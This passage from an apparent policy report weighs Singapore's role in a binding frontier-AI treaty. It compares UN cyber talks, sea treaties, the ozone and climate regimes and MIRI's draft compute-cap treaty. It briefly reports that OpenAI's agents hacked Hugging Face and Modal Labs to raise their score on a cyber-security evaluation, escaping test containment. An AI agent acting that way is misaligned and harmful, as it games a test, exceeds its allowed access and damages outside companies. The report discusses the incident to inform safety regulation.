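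The table tracks six disputed passages. It draws mainly on the comparison of drafts in Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* and on Weber's (2025) account in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions Is Partly the Fault*. Due diligence, in the last row, means that a state takes reasonable steps to stop attacks from its own territory.

| Passage | Earlier text | Final report | Who wanted the change | Effect |
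|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a cyber operation counts as a use of force | When its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force | No definition | Russia, Cuba, Iran and others | Weaker |
| Voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms | Adopt it | Keep discussing it | Russia and Iran | Weaker |
| New norms | Compile and circulate states' proposals | More norms are possible, but states need only keep talking | United States, Netherlands, Canada and others | Weaker |
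| Permanent expert group on international law | One of three groups | No such group | United States, European Union, Australia, China | Weaker |
| New binding obligations | A possibility, in the group's 2024 report | The same possibility, without a direct reference to Russia's treaty proposal | Germany and its partners wanted the reference out | Roughly the same |
| State responsibility and due diligence | Little or nothing | Subjects that states had discussed | Switzerland, European Union | Slightly stronger |

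Gafoor therefore weakened most of these passages, but he did so after objections from governments in both camps that could have blocked the whole report. Russia and Iran objected to a voluntary checklist. The United States opposed the group on international law because it expected some states to use it to prepare a treaty. Egypt, Brazil, Thailand, Switzerland and many others wanted the group and might have got it under majority voting.

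His early drafts were more ambitious than the report he presented. They are the best evidence of what he himself wanted, although an experienced chair may also include proposals in a first draft that he expects to concede.

A group of 41 states proposed letting a majority overrule a government that tried to keep an organisation out of future meetings. Russia wanted governments to be able to exclude even UN-accredited organisations. Gafoor adopted neither proposal, Weber reports.

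The last revision partly reversed the one before it. According to Digital Watch, delegates had complained that the second revision dropped references to the laws of war but kept proposals for a treaty that only a minority supported. Gafoor then removed the direct mention of Russia's proposal and listed the laws of war among the subjects states had discussed. He told delegates the next morning that he had "walked a very fine line, almost a tightrope", according to the United Nations transcript.

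The final report reaffirms in general terms that international law applies in cyberspace. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, therefore overstates the loss when it criticises the chair for removing earlier agreed language on this point. The cuts to the details of how the law applies were more damaging, and included the definition of force and a reference to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians. Weber puts some of the blame on Western governments, arguing that Russia had no reason to give ground because they never seriously threatened to let the talks fail.

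One passage of the final report matches Singapore's national position quite closely. Singapore's delegation supported carrying out the existing norms while leaving room for new ones, and thought that experience with the existing norms would show which others were needed. The report concludes that states can do both in parallel. Gafoor may have steered the text towards his government's preference, as Tallberg's theory predicts. But Indonesia held a similar view, and a neutral chair seeking a compromise would have produced much the same text.

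### What the cyber group created and what it postponed

States adopted the working group's final report on 11 July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent UN body on cyber-security, the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) describes this agreement as perhaps the group's most significant result. Like the working group, the Global Mechanism will take decisions by consensus. It will hold a full meeting each year and a review conference every five years. One expert group will work on specific security problems and another on training and support for countries that need them.

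Over its five years, the working group also agreed on eight voluntary measures to build confidence between states. It created a directory, started in May 2024, of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. Countries choose whether to name anyone, and the UN secretariat tests every six months whether the contacts respond. The directory is a fairly close precedent for Wong's incident-reporting pilot, and the tests are a small example of someone other than the governments checking that a voluntary scheme works.

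The states left the harder questions to the new body, namely how international law applies in practice, what to do with the checklist, and whether to write new norms or binding obligations. They also put off a proposed UN fund for developing countries.

### The High Seas Treaty

Lee had a much firmer mandate. In 2017, the General Assembly convened a conference to protect marine life in waters beyond any country's control. The conference's title, which appears on the first page of the United Nations' *Revised draft text of an agreement* (2019), included the words "international legally binding instrument". Delegates could still argue about how much the treaty should require, but a voluntary guide would not have been what the Assembly had asked for. They were supposed to seek consensus, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text.

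The treaty's rules on environmental impact assessment are the closest parallel to testing an AI model before release. A government must have the likely effects of certain activities assessed before it authorises them, as SPREP (2025), an environmental organisation of Pacific countries, explains. The text, available in Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), sets out roughly these steps:

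1. The government in control of a planned activity checks whether it could have more than a minor or passing effect on the sea, or effects that scientists poorly understand.
2. If the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harmful changes, the government must ensure a full assessment.
3. It notifies the public and consults others who may have an interest, including other states.
4. It publishes a report on the assessment.
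5. It decides whether the activity may go ahead.
6. If so, it monitors the effects.

Governments disagreed sharply about outside control of this process. IDDRI, a French research institute, reported during the talks that the G77, a large coalition of developing countries, wanted a more international procedure. Many developed countries, including EU members, insisted on lighter provisions with limited international oversight. The final treaty makes assessment a binding duty, but the government concerned decides whether the activity goes ahead. A scientific body can comment and make recommendations but can't forbid the activity.

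The European Union has long had demanding rules on environmental assessment at home, but its members resisted strong outside control in this treaty. A government's domestic regulation is therefore not a reliable guide to what it will accept internationally. Singapore, whose own AI rules are voluntary, could likewise accept binding rules in an AI treaty.

Lee's influence is easier to see in the procedure than in the assessment rules. The talks needed more than the four sessions the General Assembly had originally authorised. The draft that the United Nations (2022) issued in August 2022 still had square brackets around disputed wording, even in the definition of cumulative impacts. At the final session in 2023, delegates spent a week giving their views and received an updated draft over the weekend, and Lee then told them to "clean the text", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary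 report, 20 February* (2023).

Negotiators finished late on 4 March, a day after the session was due to end, Climate Diplomacy reports. Lee then refused to reopen the substance before the formal adoption in June. Her refusal probably helped protect the deal, but the General Assembly had already decided, before she became president, that the treaty would be binding.

A Singaporean draft on AI could follow the approach of the High Seas Treaty. It would require governments to have frontier models tested before release and to publish the results, which goes well beyond anything in Singapore's own AI frameworks. Balakrishnan left open who decides what happens when a test finds a dangerous ability. Under the treaty's approach, the government with control over the developer would decide, so the United States would judge American models and China would judge Chinese ones.

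### The Convention on the Law of the Sea

The 1982 Convention gives outsiders more power. If two members can't settle a dispute about its meaning, either can usually take the other to a court or tribunal whose decision binds them both. Governments can choose among the International Court of Justice, a special tribunal in Hamburg and two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides haven't chosen the same forum, the dispute normally goes to arbitration. Some subjects are exempt, such as many of a coastal state's decisions about fishing, and governments can opt out of the compulsory procedures for disputes over military activities and sea boundaries.

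The United States proposed compulsory dispute settlement in 1973 as a check on coastal states, because the Convention was going to give them rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Many smaller countries wanted to be able to make a more powerful neighbour answer their case. The Soviet Union was wary of general courts and preferred specialist arbitration, while coastal states wanted to protect their control over fishing. The Convention accommodated these objections by offering a choice of forums and exempting some disputes.

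Koh deserves little credit for the Convention's rules on compulsory dispute settlement. His predecessor, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, included compulsory settlement in his own 1975 draft, and delegates had agreed on most of the rules by the time Koh became president in 1981.

On sea boundaries, Koh broke a deadlock by making the text less precise. Some governments wanted the boundary between neighbours to be a line equally distant from both coasts, and others wanted a more flexible test of fairness. In August 1981, he proposed wording that prescribed neither method and required neighbours to reach "an equitable solution" by agreement, on the basis of international law. Both camps accepted it. The duty was vague but binding, and courts have since had to work out what it means.

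### The three texts compared

| | Binding? | How precise? | Who checks? | Who pushed it that way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber report (2025) | No | Low on how the law applies, higher on the new body's meetings | No outside checker for the norms | Western states resisted a treaty; Russia and its allies resisted detail on existing law |
| High Seas Treaty (2023), impact assessment | Yes | Fairly high on procedure, lower on how much harm is acceptable | Mainly the government in control; a scientific body can comment | The General Assembly required a binding treaty; developed states limited outside control |
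| Law of the Sea Convention (1982), dispute settlement | Yes | High on procedure | Courts and arbitrators, with exemptions | The United States and many smaller states sought it; the Soviet Union and coastal states obtained limits |

### Did the mandate decide the form?

In both sea negotiations, governments had decided to write a treaty before a Singaporean took the chair. The General Assembly had asked the earlier conference, which opened in 1973, for a convention on all matters relating to the law of the sea. The cyber group's mandate left open whether to write a treaty, and the consensus rule then allowed opponents to block one.

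The General Assembly ordered a separate committee, with an Algerian chair, to write a convention against cybercrime. The Assembly adopted that treaty in 2024, while Gafoor's group was still arguing about whether binding rules were desirable. Many of the same governments took part in both negotiations, so a general dislike of binding rules for cyberspace can't explain why only one produced a treaty.

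The mandate may be only part of the explanation, because the subject was also easier to agree on. A cybercrime treaty mostly commits governments to pursue criminals and help one another with investigations, whereas the convention Russia wanted from Gafoor's group would have governed what states do to each other.

The history of the cyber talks also suggests that the chair's nationality was not why the norms were voluntary. An earlier UN working group on the same subject, which finished in 2021 under a Swiss chair, Jürg Lauber, relied on voluntary norms too. Lauber moved ideas that lacked general agreement into a separate summary, and the group left the possibility of new binding obligations to later talks. Gafoor therefore inherited both the voluntary norms and the dispute over binding obligations.

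Governments that don't want a treaty usually resist a resolution ordering one, so a strong mandate partly reflects existing agreement. The 1982 Convention also offered most participants something, such as resource rights for coastal states and secure passage for naval powers, while Russia's cyber treaty offered Western governments little they wanted.

But once a treaty mandate exists, the chair can treat the legal form as settled and spend the time on substance. A government that wants only voluntary guidance has to explain why the conference should ignore its mandate. In the cyber group, Russia and its allies instead had to explain why a treaty was necessary.

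The resolution that opens talks on an AI convention would therefore probably matter more than who chairs them. If Singapore sponsored that resolution, the wording would be better evidence of what Singapore wants than a later chair's text, because a sponsor chooses its own opening terms. A request for "a legally binding instrument" would be strong evidence against the idea that Singapore wants only voluntary rules, while a request to "consider possible options" would leave the question almost as open as Balakrishnan's speech did.

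### Three cases, and a port's interest in sea law

Three negotiations are too few to measure a chair's influence. The subject, the decade and the voting rule all changed along with the mandate, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. All three negotiations also reached agreement, and studying failed ones might lead to different conclusions about chairs. The cases do rule out the claim that a Singaporean chair always produces a voluntary text. They don't show whether another chair would have obtained, for example, a stronger scientific body in the High Seas Treaty.

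A better objection is that Singapore had special reasons to want strong sea law. It depends on trade and lies beside one of the world's busiest straits, so it needs rules that keep shipping lanes open. Compulsory dispute settlement can also protect it from its much larger neighbours, though they can use it against Singapore too. In 2003, Malaysia used the Convention's procedures to challenge Singapore's land reclamation, and the two governments settled the case in 2005. Singapore has therefore accepted outside judgment of its own conduct when it valued the rules enough.

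Singapore's interests in AI are more mixed. A strong treaty could restrain foreign developers whom Singapore can't easily regulate alone, and would give it a way to complain when their systems attacked its hospitals or banks. But the same treaty might delay models that its companies want to use, or discourage the models' developers from investing in Singapore. Strong sea law posed no comparable threat to its shipping business, so Singapore would probably push less hard for binding AI rules than the 1982 Convention suggests. The High Seas Treaty is a somewhat better guide, because Singapore has less at stake in deep-sea wildlife than in shipping, but there Lee was carrying out an instruction from the General Assembly.

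### What strength cost in 1982

States adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. The Reagan administration objected mainly to the rules on deep-sea mining, which gave an international authority control over access to minerals and required mining companies to share technology. It had no similar objection to compulsory dispute settlement, which the United States had proposed. A government can therefore support compulsory dispute settlement and still reject a treaty because of its other rules.

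In 1994, governments including the United States negotiated changes to much of the mining section to meet such objections. The United States signed that agreement, but the Senate has still not approved it or the Convention. The United States accepts many of the Convention's other rules as customary law, which binds states because of their general practice, so its absence has done less damage than it might have. Joining doesn't guarantee compliance. China, a member, refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought under the Convention and rejected the ruling in 2016.

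Majority voting allowed the 1982 conference to adopt a demanding text over American opposition. Gafoor's group needed both the United States and Russia to agree, and it ended with voluntary norms and another forum. An AI conference that could vote could also adopt a treaty over American opposition, but leaving out the United States would do more harm than it did in 1982. The Law of the Sea Convention still governs the many other countries that fish, ship goods and claim waters, but a frontier AI treaty without the United States would not cover many of the companies whose models it was meant to control.

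## The binding treaty that frontier-risk advocates want, compared with Singapore's position

Most people who campaign for controls on frontier AI want something firmer than Singapore has proposed. The strictest want governments to stop developers from building more capable models. Others want enforceable limits on particular dangers, or only the means to slow AI down if necessary.

### What the advocates ask for

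One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about AI far more capable than people. Its governance team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The team admits that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

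The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, is less specific. The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Red lines are limits that no developer may cross, so AI could keep advancing within them. They also wanted the agreement to build on and enforce companies' voluntary commitments.

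That same month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that diplomats draw up a "framework convention" flexible enough to keep up with AI, according to PBS News' *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025). Balakrishnan raised the same instrument a year later. Russell also wanted developers to "prove safety as a condition of market access", as the makers of medicines must, so someone who asks for a framework convention does not necessarily want weak rules.

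The mildest request came from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not to slow it now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

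### How the MIRI draft would work

Scher and colleagues would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. They would prefer to limit what the model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
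| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of training compute that companies had already used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

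A compute threshold is useful only if someone can find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 taxonomy of enforcement methods, explains that inspectors must check all the computing power above the threshold, because any of it could serve for a violation (*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only whether this is technically feasible and sets aside legal and sovereignty objections). In the MIRI draft, the checking would go roughly as follows:

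1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. It moves them into declared facilities and hands over a register of their locations and serial numbers.
2. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
3. Inspectors monitor what the chips are doing. They might use cameras, measure the power supply or rerun a declared job to see whether it matches. If they still can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.
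4. If a government suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of approval, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

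The draft also restricts research. Past trends suggest that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, so a cap on computing alone would gradually stop working. Governments would have to ban some research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and penalise people who did it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

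If a state broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" that state's work on superintelligence, and the draft notes that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. States outside the treaty would lose access to new AI chips from members.

Of the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues use, the draft is very high on obligation and precision but lower on delegation than it first appears. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its own council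 vote to stop them. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to look for violations.

### Singapore's position, demand by demand

The table combines what Singapore's ministers said in autumn 2026 with the Call for Control, which Wong signed.

| Demand | What advocates want | Singapore's position | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or compute cap | MIRI: ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Company employees: only the means to slow down | Opposes a halt | Substance, for MIRI |
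| Mandatory testing | Russell: developers prove safety before they sell | Signed a call for mandatory testing; has no such law | Legal form, though a test is less than proof of safety |
| Independent access | MIRI: inspectors see training code and data | Signed a call for "sufficient" access; asks for it informally at home | Legal form, and how much access |
| Capability thresholds | Red Lines: shared limits for all advanced developers | Signed a call for states to meet when models cross thresholds | Substance, if crossing one should mean stopping |
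| Verification | MIRI: chip registers and inspections. Red Lines: verifiable limits | Open to some of the IAEA's functions | Singapore hasn't said which |
| Incident reporting | MIRI: governments must report forbidden training runs, and whistleblowers get protection | Proposed a voluntary pilot | Legal form, and which events count |
| Penalties | MIRI: sanctions and disruption. Red Lines: robust enforcement | None stated for a treaty | Singapore hasn't spoken |
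| Who is in charge | MIRI: the United States and China | Every state must have a meaningful stake | Substance |

MIRI cares most about a halt, which Balakrishnan rejects. A treaty that Singapore liked could therefore be legally binding and still not include one.

Singapore's position is closer to that of the company employees. Balakrishnan said he didn't believe in just braking, but his comparison with a fast car includes good brakes, and the employees asked for brakes that somebody could use later. It is unclear whether he would let a treaty body use the brakes. He wants safeguards to "keep pace" with AI, so he might accept a rule that holds back one dangerous model while the rest of the industry continues.

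He also came close to naming a red line at the General Assembly when, according to The Straits Times, he asked whether people would want a human or an AI to control the nuclear button. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would fit his call for clear limits on autonomous systems and would not slow commercial development. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus also discusses technical red lines and risk thresholds, but only as research priorities.

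The Call for Control and the Red Lines campaign use similar language about capability thresholds but mean different things. Under the Call, an institution would convene states once a model crosses a threshold, but those states would be free to do nothing. A red line works as its supporters intend only if the treaty specifies the consequence before anyone reaches the line.

Singapore wants every state to have a meaningful stake, which is more than MIRI's draft treaty offers. The draft gives the United States and China control because their consent is essential and a small council can act quickly. Other governments could join the council only if those two agreed. Singapore could therefore object to the draft as a small state, whatever its views on AI regulation.

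Verification would also reach further into Singapore's economy than its present laws do. The country's new data centre licence starts at 3 megawatts, and sixteen H100s with their servers need roughly 20 kilowatts, less than 1 per cent of that. IMDA's list of licensed buildings would show where the large clusters probably are, but it would not include a company with two dozen chips in an office server room.

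### One article at three strengths

Some of these gaps depend on a few words. The three versions below of an article on testing before release are an illustration, and no government has proposed any of them. The first is voluntary guidance:

> Developers of frontier AI models are encouraged to test them for dangerous capabilities before release, to involve independent evaluators where practicable, and to share what they learn.

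The second is a duty of the kind that a framework convention might contain:

> Each Party shall take appropriate measures, in the light of its national circumstances, to ensure that developers in its jurisdiction test frontier AI models before release. The Parties shall cooperate to develop common testing methods.

The third is an obligation that outsiders can verify, with a threshold and deadlines:

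> 1. Each Party shall forbid developers in its jurisdiction to use or release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an evaluator accredited by the Secretariat has tested it for the capabilities in Annex A. Before the test begins, the evaluator shall confirm that the model cannot reach outside networks.
> 2. The developer shall send the results to the Secretariat at least 30 days before release. If the model has a capability in Annex A, the Party shall block its release until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards are adequate.
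> 3. The Party shall report any escape from a test to the Secretariat within 72 hours of its discovery.
> 4. The Secretariat may inspect the developer's premises at 48 hours' notice.

The threshold in the third version is a hundred times MIRI's cap, because this article regulates the most powerful models and doesn't ban them.

The July 2026 intrusion shows what the differences would mean for a developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cyber-security evaluation. OpenAI was therefore already testing when the harm occurred.

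The voluntary version would have required nothing of OpenAI. The company could even have said it was following the guidance, which encourages testing but does not mention how secure the testing should be.

Under the second version, the United States would have had a duty, but OpenAI would have had one only if American law imposed it. The US government could have argued that leaving the tests to the company was "appropriate", and other states would have had little basis to dispute that.

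Assuming the agents' model was above the threshold, the third version would have required OpenAI to have an outside evaluator check that the test environment was isolated before the agents ran. The evaluator might have found the way out, though evaluators can miss flaws. A clause covering only test results would not have covered the problem. Drafters who copy the phrase "pre-deployment testing" from the Call for Control should therefore add a rule on containment during the test.

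The 72-hour reporting deadline would have made less difference. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered its agents' likely role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, well within the deadline. The bigger problem was the week before the discovery. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Wong's pilot, which would collect reports from users as well as developers, might have helped link the break-in to OpenAI's agents. A voluntary scheme with wide participation could have been more useful here than a strict deadline for the developer alone.

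The MIRI draft would have applied much earlier. If it had been in force when OpenAI trained the model, the training itself would almost certainly have been illegal.

### Does a soft first text limit what comes later?

Singapore would probably start at the first or second strength, and advocates might fear that governments would stay there. The ozone and climate treaties both began with soft framework conventions but led to very different results.

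| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Vienna, March 1985: no required cuts | May 1992: developed countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| First protocol | Montreal, September 1987: halve the use of CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, by 1999 | Kyoto, December 1997: developed countries to cut emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
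| Protocol took effect | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| United States | Ratified the protocol | Signed the protocol but never ratified it |
| Next steps | Tighter deadlines in 1990 and 1992; developed countries ended most CFC production by 1996 | Paris Agreement, 2015: each country sets its own target |
| Result | Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-destroying substances | Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level |

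The ozone case shows that strict requirements can follow a soft first treaty. Governments went from the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts, to a binding schedule of cuts in 30 months. Softness alone doesn't explain the climate result, because the 1992 climate convention asked for more than the Vienna Convention had.

Other features of the first texts had more influence. In 1985, governments could not agree on CFC limits, so they adopted a resolution alongside the Vienna Convention to keep negotiating a protocol and aim to finish in 1987. The Montreal Protocol then let a large majority tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its list, and the new cuts bound every party without further ratification. Parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so their decisions normally need consensus.

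The climate convention also listed the developed countries that had to act first. That list did restrict the later Kyoto Protocol, which followed the same division and set no target for China. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also requiring developing countries to limit their emissions in the same period. An AI framework convention could cause a similar problem if it put duties only on states that had frontier developers in 2026 and companies elsewhere then caught up.

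The second version of the testing article above has no date for a protocol and no way to tighten the rule. A Singaporean drafter could add both without making the initial duty heavier. For example, the convention could require parties to open talks on a testing protocol within a year and let two-thirds of them update the list of dangerous capabilities. Opposing those additions would show that a government was resisting future obligations and not just immediate ones.

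### Which conditions AI shares

Few companies train frontier AI models, just as a small number of companies made most of the world's ozone-depleting CFCs. The chip supply is even more concentrated. Scher and colleagues estimate that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print these chips' finest details. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and an AI treaty could restrict trade in AI chips in much the same way.

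Some producers also want common rules. In 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC maker, accepted the need for international limits, partly because American rules alone would not have bound its foreign competitors. AI companies face a similar problem, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios.

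The comparison is weaker on cost. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company expected to sell substitutes. Frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no harmless substitute can do everything they do. MIRI would allow specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis, but these wouldn't replace a general model that can write software and run a company's accounts. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels, which whole economies depend on.

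Officials can count FLOP, just as they can count tonnes of CFCs. But a tonne of CFCs does the same damage every year, while the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, so an AI protocol would need frequent updates to stay equally strict. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

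Incomplete scientific agreement doesn't necessarily prevent a binding treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But they had regular scientific assessments and a danger they could measure from the ground. Regular scientific assessments of AI are just beginning. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on the day of the Call for Control, and António Guterres asked frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Researchers still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and no instrument measures that risk as directly as a spectrometer measures ozone.

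The United States pushed for strong ozone limits but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Its position on AI, along with China's, may matter more than any of the other conditions. AI has a concentrated supply, as ozone-depleting chemicals did, but limiting it would be costly, as with greenhouse gases. A framework convention could therefore lead to firm rules, but might not.

### Advocates' objection that AI moves too fast

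Even the successful ozone treaty process may be too slow for AI. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it would fall about fifteenfold in the 30 months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and more than 60-fold by the time the Protocol took effect. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP set at the start would by then allow models as capable as those that once needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend might slow, but negotiators would be unwise to count on it.

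Scher and colleagues add that delay makes verification harder, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities once they see how valuable AI is to them. Controls on training are also no longer enough if someone has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm. Governments must then control how people run the model as well, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

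These are strong reasons to want a binding treaty early, but they don't show that one is achievable. No government has proposed anything like the MIRI draft. The UN's next conference on AI governance is in May 2027. The Stack describes it only as a move towards international regulation, and notes that the UN has very little direct power to enforce rules. Voluntary agreements can be reached sooner. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Call for Control, governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

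MIRI accepts part of this answer. Because the full treaty is out of reach, it proposes to get there in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between states. Wong's incident-reporting pilot would fit that first stage quite well. MIRI and Singapore disagree about what should follow, since MIRI's stages lead to a halt, which Singapore has ruled out.

A voluntary stage also has limits. Scher and colleagues argue that a voluntary chip register would not reassure anyone, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They are probably right about chips, since a hidden stock could give one side a decisive lead. Incident reports need less trust, because a warning about one flaw is useful even if the sender keeps other flaws secret.

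The greater risk is that governments cite a voluntary scheme as a reason not to negotiate anything stronger. That would be a loss only where they could have agreed on more, as they may already be able to do on reporting. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, favour a legal duty to disclose breaches, so a treaty that only encouraged disclosure would be weaker than what they say they would accept.

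## Whether light-touch rules are what make Singapore acceptable to Washington and Beijing

One argument for letting Singapore broker a treaty between the United States and China is that it threatens neither with strict rules. If that is why they accept Singapore, it has a reason to keep any draft light, whatever its own views on regulation, because it might lose the role if the draft were demanding.

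Neither government seems to have explained publicly why it deals with Singapore, so the evidence is indirect. If light-touch rules are what make Singapore acceptable, both powers should prefer light rules for AI and should sign texts from hosts with light rules more readily than texts from hosts with strict ones. They should also have become less willing to deal with Singapore after September 2026, when it signed a call for mandatory testing.

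### What the United States objects to

The US government does prefer voluntary rules for its AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that uses his preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Companies set up internal controls for training and using their models, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks.
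2. Internal teams check that the controls work.
3. Outside auditors or evaluators check them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It does leave open the option of writing the measures into law later. Singapore's ministers could sign something similar without changing their domestic policy.

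But Trump also objects to international rules in principle. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told Singapore International Cyber Week on 13 October that governments could not leave cyber-security to slow international institutions or "global governance frameworks", according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. He wanted "trusted and willing partners" to act without waiting for an agreement that suited the most reluctant.

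Cairncross was talking about cyber-security, and the reports of his speech don't mention Singapore's proposed convention, but his objection applies to it too. Balakrishnan favours the UN because every state belongs to it, while Cairncross thinks talks on that scale are slow and end in weak agreements. A softer draft would not change his mind, and might confirm his opinion of such talks.

Washington is also willing to impose binding rules on AI when it writes them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It feared that smugglers would pass the chips on to China. The rules also cover data centres worldwide that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

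Two weeks later, the US official Jacob Helberg said Washington wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He also praised Singapore's cooperation with American export officials, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Singapore's agencies were investigating, among others, Megaspeed, a local cloud company suspected of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

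In this case, Washington praised strict enforcement. According to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*, Wong said the two governments were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said Singapore was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring. Singapore is therefore prepared to let a foreign government check companies on its territory, at least when its chip supply depends on doing so. It might find a treaty clause on chip inspections easier to accept than its AI frameworks suggest.

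A defender of the light-touch argument could reply that Washington may well want Singapore to be strict about chips and lenient about models, because chip controls restrain China whereas AI safety rules would restrain American developers. That is plausible, but it means that Washington cares much more about whom a rule restrains than about Singapore's general preference for voluntary rules.

### What China wants

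China regulates AI firmly at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on content, training data and personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

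Many of these rules aim to control what people see and say online, so we can't infer from them whether Beijing would let a foreign evaluator examine a Chinese frontier model. But a government with this much binding AI law is unlikely to value Singapore mainly for having so little. Beijing guards its sovereignty, so it may want light international rules even though its own are strict. In that case, it would look for a broker that respected its control over Chinese companies, whether that broker's domestic rules were strict or lenient.

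China is also more comfortable with the UN than the United States is. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on creating an international AI institution. In the UN cyber talks, China was among the governments that wanted more attention to binding obligations.

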